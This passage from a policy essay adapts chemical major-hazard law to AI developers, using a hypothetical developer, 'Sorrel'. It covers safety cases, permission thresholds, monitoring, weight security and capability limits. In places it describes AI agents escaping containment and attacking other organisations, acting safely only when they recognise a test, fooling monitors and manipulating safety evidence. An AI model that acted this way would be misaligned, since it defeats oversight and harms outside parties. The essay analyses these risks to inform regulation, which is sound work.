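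Nine governments closed 67 sites, or 0.6% of the total, over those four years because of serious deficiencies. Broader figures on enforcement are nearly useless for judging how strict a country is. The Netherlands and Romania accounted for 93% of the 8,207 coercive measures that the European Commission recorded for 2015 to 2018.

Regulators also depend heavily on what operators tell them, both before and after an accident. Salvi and colleagues found that every company they surveyed had an internal system for reporting incidents, but that the companies lacked clear criteria for what to report. Inspectors can measure a tank or test a switch themselves, but at an AI developer they would need the company's help even to find out which models it was running and what those models had permission to do.

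### Which duties have the best support

Wood Environment & Infrastructure Solutions' *Review of the monitoring system under the Seveso-III-Directive* (2018) acknowledged that it was unclear which of the directive's measures worked best. The consultants asked officials to score each measure's contribution to reducing risk, from 1 to 5. The average scores were:

| Measure | National authorities (22 responses) | EU and international bodies (5 responses) |
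|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Safety report | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Internal emergency plan | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| External emergency plan | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Land-use planning | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Safety management system | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Notification | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Prevention policy | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Information for the public | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Public participation | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Access to justice | 3.2 | 3.4 |

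The scores are professional judgements, and the national authorities gave the highest score to inspection, which is their own job. The consultants thought the authorities undervalued public participation.

A few of these measures have more support. The evidence for the safety report is the British survey. For safety management systems, the consultants cite a 1999 study that traced 66% of the major accidents in the EU database to management failures. That is a good reason to regulate management, but it does not show that legally requiring a management system improves management. The case for inspection rests on accidents like Texas City, where more inspection might have helped. Notification, emergency plans and public information may well be sensible, but the case for them, and for the exact thresholds, rests mostly on experience and common sense.

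Legislators writing site rules for AI could therefore borrow the duty to analyse hazards and defend the analysis to a regulator. They could have some confidence that it would change what companies do, but they could not promise fewer accidents. Requiring developers to report near misses, under a fixed definition, for a year or two before the other duties began would make the rules easier to judge later. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, far fewer than HSE's 120 new entrants, so even good records would probably never show statistically whether the rules had worked.

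## What a major-hazard regime for AI developers would look like

A law like COMAH for AI would apply to developers because of the models they hold and what they let those models do, whether or not they sell anything. Researchers have already worked out some parts of such a law. Buhl and colleagues (2024) give an early account of how a developer could write a safety case for a frontier model, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how much risk is too much. More recently, Maheshwari and colleagues describe what a report on internal use should contain, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the facts that developers should disclose.

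None of them tried to adapt all of COMAH. The table separates what they and others have proposed from what is only extrapolated from the chemical rules.

| Element | Version for an AI developer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whoever controls a model's weights or permissions | Extrapolation |
| Site | Every system on which the operator's models run or through which they act | Extrapolation |
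| Dangerous inventory | Weights, abilities, computing power and permissions | Extrapolation, using the risk factors of Maheshwari and colleagues |
| Thresholds and tiers | Computing power for the lower tier, abilities or permissions for the upper | Koessler and colleagues for the measures; the tiers are extrapolation |
| Notification | Notice before training, including planned uses and permissions | The EU's AI Act for the timing, Charnock and colleagues for much of the content |
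| Safety report | An argument that the operator has controlled each possible major accident | Buhl and colleagues; Maheshwari and colleagues |
| Review after changes | A revised report before a risky new permission takes effect | Maheshwari and colleagues for the triggers; waiting for approval is extrapolation |
| Emergency plans and neighbours | Plans to stop agents and warn the organisations they can reach | Extrapolation |
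| Inspection and prohibition | Officials test safeguards and can withdraw a permission | Partly the SAFE AI Act draft, which would put evaluators inside companies; the rest is extrapolation |

### The operator and the site

Under COMAH, the operator is whoever runs the site. AI developers often rent space in data centres, where the data-centre company locks the doors and maintains the machines but the developer decides who can copy the weights and what the model may do. Control of the model matters more than control of the building, so the developer should be the operator even in a building it does not own. The data-centre company could have narrower duties, such as guarding the machines and reporting break-ins.

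When two organisations share control, each should answer for the part it controls. In AISI's hacking exercise, for example, AISI decided what the agents could reach, while Anthropic presumably kept the weights.

If an AI law applied its thresholds to each location separately, as COMAH does, Sorrel could perhaps stay below them by training its model in one rented data centre, running agents in a second and testing them through a contractor. The law should instead treat all three as one site. The internet connection that Irregular left open would then have been part of the developers' own sites, and they would have had to check it. In principle, this deals with scattered work fairly well, but a Californian inspector would still need another government's help to enter a data centre abroad.

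### What counts as the dangerous inventory

A chemical operator can measure its hazard in tonnes, but an AI operator would have to consider four things: the model's weights, its abilities, the computing power available to it and its permissions. For theft, only the weights and abilities matter much, because a thief will supply the computing power and can grant the model any permission. All four matter if the danger comes from the developer's own agents.

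COMAH adds flammable gases together because each is dangerous by itself, but a model's abilities and permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Maheshwari and colleagues treat harm as requiring means, motive and opportunity all at once, which suggests multiplying scores for abilities and permissions rather than adding them. If a regulator scored each from 0 to 1, a weak model with wide permissions might get 0.1 for abilities and 0.9 for permissions, and a stronger model with moderate permissions might get 0.5 for both. Each model's scores add up to 1, but multiplying them gives 0.09 for the first model and 0.25 for the second.

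Even the multiplied score would look more precise than it was, because permissions have no unit like the tonne. The regulator could avoid this false precision by listing the permissions that matter, such as launching training runs, reading weights, editing monitoring code and using the open internet.

COMAH counts substances that could form if a process went out of control, and this rule is easier to adapt to AI. An AI operator could likewise count the abilities its model would have without its refusals, or with better tools. In Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case, the developer allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for a certain amount of further training. It must write a new safety case once the model exceeds that allowance.

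### Thresholds and tiers

Koessler and colleagues compare thresholds based on training computation, a model's abilities, and risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Developers can easily measure training computation, and can predict it before training starts, but it is a very rough guide to risk, so they would use it only as a first filter. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide and could trigger extra precautions. Risk itself is the ideal measure, but estimates of it are too unreliable to settle a decision. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use limits on risk to help choose the ability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds.

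A major-hazard regime for AI developers could have two tiers. The lower tier could cover anyone who holds the unreleased weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would exclude released weights because otherwise every university that downloaded a large open model would count as a hazardous site. Operators in this tier would have to notify the regulator, keep a prevention policy and secure the weights. The upper tier would apply once a test showed that a model had a dangerous ability, or once the model was given a listed permission. Its operators would also have to produce a safety report.

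One company's rules already include a trigger based on permissions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires its regular risk reports to cover any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

Legislators would also have to decide how much risk to accept. According to Koessler and colleagues, the British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, regulators accept a yearly likelihood of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

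The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No developer could show from experience that it met this limit. If ten AI systems ran for ten years without such a disaster, and the risk was constant, a developer could conclude from those 100 system-years with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 3% a year, 300,000 times the limit.

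Because there is little data on past incidents, Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting records of near misses and small harms. They also suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps towards a disaster, so that nobody can easily adjust the total to fit the limit. These ideas would help over time, but for now a test based on precautions is more workable, because an inspector doesn't need to know the yearly risk of catastrophe to see that Sorrel lacks a safeguard its competitors use.

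Comparisons with competitors can also weaken a safety law. Maheshwari and colleagues would let a developer argue that its internal model adds little risk beyond what publicly available AI already poses. The operator of a chemical works can't excuse a leaking tank because the works next door leaks too. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies take their competitors' future systems into account, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. An AI law should therefore count the whole risk a site creates, at least for preventable incidents such as the theft or escape of a model.

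### Notification

The early notice under the EU's AI Act mainly concerns computing power. It would be more useful if it included what Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose: which tasks an internal model does, how long it works without a person steering it, roughly how many employees can use it, and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

Developers may object that competitors would learn about a new model long before its release. In response, the paper proposes publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Sorrel would submit its notice before training, and a second one before January if its plans had changed.

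### Safety cases since 2024

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds. A developer could argue that its system is:

- unable to cause serious harm;
- under controls that would stop it;
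- trustworthy enough not to cause harm even if it could; or
- safe in the judgement of other AI systems that are themselves reliable.

One 2024 prediction was that developers would first argue that their models were unable to cause major harm, and that this argument would fail as models improved. At the time, there were no well-established methods for making other safety arguments.

That has largely happened at Anthropic. By February 2026, the company found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked (Anthropic, 2026). It had promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by its models instead of relying only on those assessments. It had tried the format in a 2025 pilot, which it published with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

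These documents now look much like safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, gives evidence for each of its numbered claims about sabotage, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed Mythos Preview in April. A further report in August ran to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, which found that Anthropic had formalised only one of its three accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because of the year's cybersecurity incidents. The August report also disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that appears to be stronger than Mythos and that Anthropic does not plan to release, so it is practical to write a safety report on a model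 that will not be sold.

The main difference from COMAH is that Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic requires an outside review only in some circumstances, and it can rewrite its own rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The 2026 rewrite dropped the idea of meeting such a standard regardless of competitors, on the grounds that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic now recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and which arguments are good enough, as a regulator would under a site law.

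Governments have moved less far in this direction. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to justify in detail why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Maheshwari and colleagues regard this as close to a safety case, but the Code leaves the decision to the company.

### Sorrel's safety report in January

Under COMAH's timetable, Sorrel would send the regulator one safety report before training the model and a fuller one before staff began using it in January. The factual part of the outline below is based on COMAH, and the argument is based on Buhl and Maheshwari's papers. Sorrel and the details in the outline are invented.

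The report would begin with the site and the inventory. Sorrel keeps the weights in two rented data centres. It has an ordinary version of the model and a helpful-only version that 12 researchers can use. Its agents may edit research code and run small experiments, but they may not launch training runs, read weights or use the open internet. The next part would cover the possible major accidents:

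| Possible accident | Sorrel's claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | Nobody can copy them alone | Two people must approve each copy, and hired hackers failed to get one out | A foreign intelligence service may be better than the hired hackers |
| An employee misuses the helpful-only version | Sorrel would notice in time | Background checks, and logs that a separate team reads | The team reads the logs a day late |
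| Agents break out and attack another company | They have no route to the internet, and monitors would catch an attempt | Engineers probed the network, and monitors caught 188 of 200 staged attempts | The 12 misses may have a common cause |
| Agents tamper with the next model's training | Only people can launch a training run | Access records, and human review of changes to training code | A reviewer may miss a subtle change |

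The last column matters because Maheshwari and colleagues want each report to give the strongest arguments against its conclusions. They also want developers to explain why they left out any evidence, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the omission was deliberate. Details about employees would go in a confidential annex.

Sorrel would then describe its emergency plan and finish with the limits of the argument. It might say the report stops being valid if the agents get a new listed permission, the weights move to another data centre, or further training exceeds a set amount.

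### The change in March

In March, Sorrel wants to let the model launch training runs. The model's abilities have not changed, and Sorrel has learned nothing new about its motives. But Sorrel's argument against tampering depends on the claim that only people can launch a training run, which will be false as soon as the permission takes effect.

Sorrel would need a new claim, perhaps that agents cannot train a dangerous successor without a person noticing. To support it, Sorrel could limit the computing power for each run and keep logs that the agents can't edit. Throughout February, it could also let the agents propose runs but have staff launch them, and report how often the staff found something wrong.

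Timing is the biggest difference between a site law and current proposals. Under the guide by Maheshwari and colleagues, a developer does not normally have to report adding a single tool, but it has 14 days to report an increase in means, motive or opportunity. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. In both cases, the model could be in use before anyone outside the developer read the report or analysis.

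COMAH expressly makes an operator wait for the regulator's conclusions only when a change affects the inventory. Sorrel therefore has to wait in March if permissions count as inventory. Otherwise, the change is like the temporary pipe at Flixborough, and Sorrel could send the revised pages and go ahead.

Waiting would hurt a company in a race, so the regulator should have a deadline, such as the 30 days the FDA has to review a new drug trial. It should also require few permissions. Sorrel adjusts its model daily, but a quarterly update of the kind Maheshwari and colleagues propose would be enough to catch small changes that add up.

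### Emergency plans and neighbours

Sorrel's internal emergency plan would cover what to do if the precautions failed. It would specify who can stop every agent at any hour, how they would cut off the network and preserve the logs, and whom they would call. Staff would rehearse the plan. A rehearsal at OpenAI might have shown that warnings, such as the one about the agents' message board, were not reaching its leaders.

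The external plan is harder to apply to AI, because the harm isn't confined to the area around a site. Koessler and colleagues point out that American nuclear safety goals consider individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. For AI, they think the area may have to be unlimited, since a cyberattack can strike any connected system. Keeping flats away from Sorrel's data centre would therefore not protect residents in the way that keeping them away from a chemical works does.

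Safety instructions for the public are no easier to transfer. The neighbours of a chemical works can be told to stay indoors with the windows shut, but there is no comparable advice for everyone an escaped agent might harm.

For cyberattacks, a law could define neighbours by connection instead of distance. Sorrel's neighbours would be its contractors, its data-centre companies and the large platforms that agents tend to reach first, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Sorrel would keep a contact for each and warn them within hours. A national cybersecurity agency, not the local council, would write the external plan. Developers that use the same testing contractor would be the counterpart to COMAH's "domino groups", because one mistake can affect them all, as it did Irregular's clients.

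This fix does not work for every accident. If a thief used Sorrel's model to help make a biological weapon, the victims might have no connection to Sorrel. The only useful external plan would be the country's general plan for epidemics.

### Inspection and prohibition

Some of an inspector's checks would be simple. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. Filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An inspector might have found the lapse by sending a few questions the filters should block through a contractor's account.

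Other evidence is much harder to judge, and inspectors may not be able to judge it well. The developers know far more about their models than any official does, and they pay better. Buhl and colleagues accept much of this, and warn that errors and confirmation bias can badly affect safety cases unless the reviewer is capable, and that regulators may need to pay unusually high salaries. They advise regulators not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust.

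They reply partly that a regulator writing detailed rules would need even more expertise than one reviewing the developer's argument, because nobody yet knows which precautions are reliable enough. Only a few developers would need review, and they can afford the work. A new regulator could pay outsiders to write an opposing "risk case". It could also begin by giving advice and take on the power to refuse later. They think a developer that can't produce an adequate safety case for a very dangerous system should not deploy it.

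Outsiders have also found faults when developers gave them access. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, which the companies then strengthened.

The reply is convincing for safeguards, which an inspector can test by attacking them, but weaker for claims about a model's motives. Maheshwari and colleagues expect arguments about motive to become the most important eventually, because very capable models with wide access will have the means and opportunity to do harm. An inspector would be nearly as uncertain about a model's motives as the developer. The regulator would then have to choose between trusting the company and refusing permission without proof of danger.

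Inspectors also need to check more than the paperwork. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that, before the Fukushima disaster, people in Japan's nuclear industry overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge" while formally complying with the rules.

If the inspectors found a serious deficiency, the regulator could prohibit one permission or one series of tests and let the rest of the company keep working, much as COMAH allows a regulator to close a single storage area. A prohibition on Sorrel's agents launching training runs would return the company to its position in February, though it would still have to guard the weights.

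### Copies, and a hazard that can act

Much of the debate about treating AI as a physical hazard concerns the comparison with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The common objections are that AI is software, changes quickly, is hard to monitor and belongs mostly to private companies, and that people agree less about its dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts and warnings about what failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses do not require the two technologies to be closely alike.

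Hatz included only works that set out to draw such lessons, so they were likely to find some. A legislator who copies a duty also needs the two hazards to be alike in whatever way makes that duty work, and a comparison can be useful without that likeness. Hatz found the works on domestic safety regulation quite optimistic, but they mostly recommend adapting the nuclear and aviation models instead of copying them.

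COMAH's duties rely on chemicals failing in ways that the safety report does not affect. An AI agent, by contrast, might behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Maheshwari and colleagues advise developers to consider whether a misbehaving model could read the published report. Anthropic expects that AI may eventually do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments. The company would then have to consider whether the AI had manipulated the evidence.

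This also undermines a standard safety calculation. If three monitors each miss 1 attempt in 10 and fail independently, all three will miss only 1 in 1,000. An agent that looks for a trick that fools all three could raise that rate to 1 in 10 or higher. The remedy comes more from security than from chemical safety. Sorrel should test its controls as though the model were trying to defeat them, using testers who gain from defeating them. That helps as long as the testers are at least as inventive as the model.

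The other difficulty is that model weights can be copied. An inspector can see whether a tank still holds its 200 tonnes of LPG, but finding a model's weights in place would not show whether someone had stolen a copy. Hatz notes that this has no direct parallel in nuclear control. Some researchers would therefore monitor computer chips, although Hatz notes that these are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Monitoring chips could reveal a large training run, but not the copying of weights, which fit on ordinary storage.

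A better fix is to place the duties on whoever controls the weights, wherever the copies are. If Sorrel sent a copy to a contractor, the contractor would take on the duty to guard it, and Sorrel would have to check that the contractor was able to. Nuclear law offers a precedent for also holding the controller liable for what thieves do with the weights. Kierans and colleagues report that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate, and argue for similar responsibility in AI.

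Such a law could not make someone who stole a model comply, and it would do little once a developer had published its weights for anyone to download. But it would cover Sorrel's stronger version in storage, in use and in a contractor's hands. The duties would apply to the company and whatever it did with its models, in any location, so little would remain of the idea of a regulated "site".

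## Rules attached to the developer and its conduct

If an AI law has to cover a developer's models in rented data centres and on contractors' test systems, legislators could place duties on the company instead of on particular sites. This is called entity-based regulation. Alternatively, they could write conduct-based rules, which govern what a developer does, as traffic laws govern how people drive.

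In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in detail that regulation should start with the company. They want laws to put less weight on individual models and their uses, though they would not scrap such rules entirely.

### Banks and drugs

American law regulates medicines drug by drug, but many of its rules for banks depend on the bank's size and other characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a good reason for the difference. Once a manufacturer has shipped a pill, nothing it does later will normally make that pill more dangerous. But a bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Banks also change their products quickly, while drug development is slow and changes little from year to year.

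In both respects, frontier AI is more like banking. A developer keeps running and altering its model while attackers keep finding new ways to make it misbehave. The comparison is weaker when the developer has published the model's weights, because the developer can no longer change the copies. It is strongest for internal use, where a developer can make a model more dangerous without changing it, as Sorrel does when it lets its model launch training runs in March.

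Ball and Ramakrishnan object to rules on how AI is used partly because a model may learn to deceive people during training, and its users can do little to detect this. Such rules can also burden far too many people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have regulated AI that influenced decisions about jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

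### Risks that belong to no single model

Some of the dangers inside a developer don't come from the properties of any particular model. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method from a company that guards its weights well, then use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's AI safe, or managers might quietly abolish an internal check. A rule that requires testing models would miss these dangers. Legislators could try to regulate dangerous algorithms directly, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that describing them in a public rule might reveal the secret.

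Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a very capable agent that lacks useful information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test on its own, but the agent could get the information from the weaker model. COMAH adds up the chemicals at a site for a similar reason.

These examples are hypothetical, but they are good evidence that testing models one at a time isn't enough. They don't show that the law must select companies by size, because a law could identify a developer by its models and still require it to vet its staff.

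### Who has duties, and what the duties are

A law's trigger decides who has duties, and its substance is what they must do. Legislators can choose the two separately:

| | Substance: particular models | Substance: the company's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger: training a large model** | Test each large model before release | After training one large model, guard all weights and research secrets |
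| **Trigger: research spending** | If spending is high enough, test each new model before release | If spending is high enough, guard all weights and research secrets |

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer the bottom right-hand cell but think the one above it could be a sensible intermediate step. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim, expressly or foreseeably, at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and legislators could count only spending on computing power.

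This trigger does not depend on sales. Safe Superintelligence might avoid the heavier state duties because it has no revenue, but it would be a covered developer if it spent enough. Because planned spending counts, a company could have duties before it had trained anything.

The main alternative is to base the rules on the amount of computing power used in training. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That month, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by spending longer on each question and by using reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025)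 warned that frontier AI laws relied on an assumption about scale that was becoming less reliable.

There is now stronger evidence for this. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included models that advanced the frontier, and some took far less.

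The laws in California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, which could be a serious problem. A more capable model trained with less computation could fall outside them, unless later fine-tuning, which the statutes count, raised its total above the threshold. This could happen even if a larger model had already made its developer a frontier developer, because the laws' duties on catastrophic risk concern frontier models. A site law whose lower tier started at 10²⁶ operations would have the same gap. The EU's lower threshold would cover more of these models.

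A trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid the problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law.

They list possible duties without choosing between them, partly because they may disagree. The lightest duty would be for a developer to disclose its riskiest activities, including important internal uses of AI. A stricter law could require a risk-management plan, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest option would be for the government to regulate developers like nuclear power stations, with operating licences, continuous inspection, security clearances and compulsory staff training.

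Their suggestion for disclosure is particularly useful for internal systems. A developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in models it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report any major decision likely to make its AI much more capable or substantially increase the risk of severe harm. Nobody would have to decide whether the result was a "new" model, which would help address Kwon and Casper's complaint about systems that change daily. But somebody at the company would still have to recognise a major decision, which the staff at Flixborough failed to do.

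### Subsidiaries and smaller firms

A company that spent $1.2 billion a year on research could split that spending among three subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops held in 2023, describe similar behaviour by many people who split large payments because American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related companies as one. Banking regulators look at who controls a group of firms, and courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company's debts. They expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

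This argument is convincing for subsidiaries, because the state laws already count affiliates' revenue and a spending test could do the same. It is less convincing for accounting, since much of the work on an AI model could be classified as either research or ordinary product engineering. A developer could also pay an independent firm to do some of the research. An honest company might drop below the threshold by finding a cheaper way to train.

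A harder objection is that dangerous models might spread to firms well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation might then be inadequate, but say it would still be necessary because the most advanced developers would pose risks of their own. They admit they "do not have any very good answer" for everyone else. They say strict rules on possessing or using powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

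That answer supports special rules for the largest developers but leaves a gap. Models have already attacked real organisations during tests run by AISI and Irregular, neither of which is likely to spend $1 billion a year on building frontier models. A law that made developers check their contractors could cover Irregular, but it would not cover AISI, which was testing on its own behalf.

### Rules on conduct alone

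A purely conduct-based law would cover AISI and Irregular because of what they did. Its duties might look like this:

| Conduct | Sample duty | Who would have it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Tell a regulator before starting a large training run, and have a plan for stopping it | Any company, university or public body that starts one |
| Storing weights | Limit who can copy them, hire people to try to steal them, and report a theft at once | Developers, and contractors or data-centre companies that hold copies |
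| Giving an agent authority | Check its containment and name someone who can stop it before letting it launch training runs or use the open internet | Anyone who grants the permission, including a government tester |

The duties to secure model weights are closest to being ready. Toner and Fist thought so in 2023, because existing software standards cover much of the work, including penetration testing and insider-threat programmes. They thought it was too early to require specific tests for dangerous capabilities. The rules on authority are more speculative, but they apply directly to the kind of decision Sorrel makes in March.

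Conduct rules need careful drafting because they can cover ordinary users. A rule about giving AI systems authority would apply to a shopkeeper who lets an AI agent order stock, and a rule about storing weights would apply to a student who downloads an open model. The law would need to exempt them, probably with a threshold for the model or a list of dangerous permissions. Either would bring back some of the problems Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid.

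Rules that cover everyone who holds a model are also harder to enforce. A regulator can keep a list of ten large companies and visit each one, but it may not know who else has a copy of a model. It would therefore make sense to put the expensive duties, such as audits, on the largest developers, and a few simple ones, such as guarding unreleased weights, on everyone who has them.

A conduct rule can also be a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research leading towards superintelligence. Governments would track AI chips and check how people used them. These rules would apply even if no one planned to release the resulting model. A ban on this scale would need much stronger justification than a duty to guard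 weights, and enforcing it would require cooperation between governments that do not trust each other.

### Hadfield's register of models

Both entity-based and conduct-based laws would work better if regulators knew which models existed. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026) revisits a 2023 proposal she made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly for a national register of frontier models. The register would have started with models just beyond GPT-4, which was the largest available at the time. They chose that threshold because the government lacked knowledge of models beyond it, and they did not claim that danger began there.

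The developer would tell the government how much computing power and data it had used, where the data came from, how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the model had, what safety tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. It would not have to pass a test, and the government would keep the information confidential. New York's disclosure statement, by contrast, does not have to name any model.

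Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers have to check that someone may legally work. This would give developers, including those abroad, a strong reason to register. If one developer discovered a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could also suspend the registration of similar models, and buyers would have to stop using them.

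The off-switch works only if the developer has customers, so it would do nothing about Sorrel's stronger version. Hadfield's proposal covers developers "seeking to deploy" a model, and she leaves open whether a business that uses a downloaded model only for its own work should have to check registration. Legislators could instead require registration before training or internal use. Data-centre companies, rather than buyers, could then check the register before renting out large amounts of computing power.

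Toner and Fist discuss a milder version in which these companies would identify their largest customers and ask them about their plans. They warn that heavier rules might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips that are harder to monitor. Relying on these companies to check developers also fails if the developer owns the data centre.

Hadfield proposes registering AI agents too, so that anyone dealing with one could find out who was legally responsible for it. A supplier, for example, would know whom to sue if an agent broke a contract. Registration would help less with a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because an agent using stolen credentials doesn't need to show its registration.

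### Limits on how capable AI may become

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on a limit and not train models beyond it until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal is more ambitious than telling the government about a model. It would regulate development itself, and a company could break the limit without releasing the model.

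The proposed measure is perplexity, which comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss, or log-perplexity, of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower scores. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

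Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did say that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost". They want a shared rule because of that competitive disadvantage. For now the proposal is only an invitation to other companies, although the draft SAFE AI Act would let the US government limit the growth of capabilities.

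Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网科技 gives the details in a Chinese news report on the reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit based on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

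Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training in ways that worsened the loss without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

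Companies also divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its perplexity look lower. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of one quarter. The first treats the word as one token, so its perplexity is 4. The second splits it into two tokens with a probability of one half each, so its perplexity is 2, although its prediction is no better. Measuring loss per character of text would largely solve this problem.

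Even a well-measured limit might only slow AI progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities grew 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behaved similarly, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially once the cap had pushed companies to put all their effort into other methods.

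These are objections to using perplexity as the only measure, and Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements". Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure is closest to what critics fear about internal use, but it may be the hardest to get right, since Anthropic has had to answer a similar question mainly by surveying its staff. An outside body would need to check any of these figures, because each company has an interest in staying just below the limit.

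### Defective products and dangerous activities

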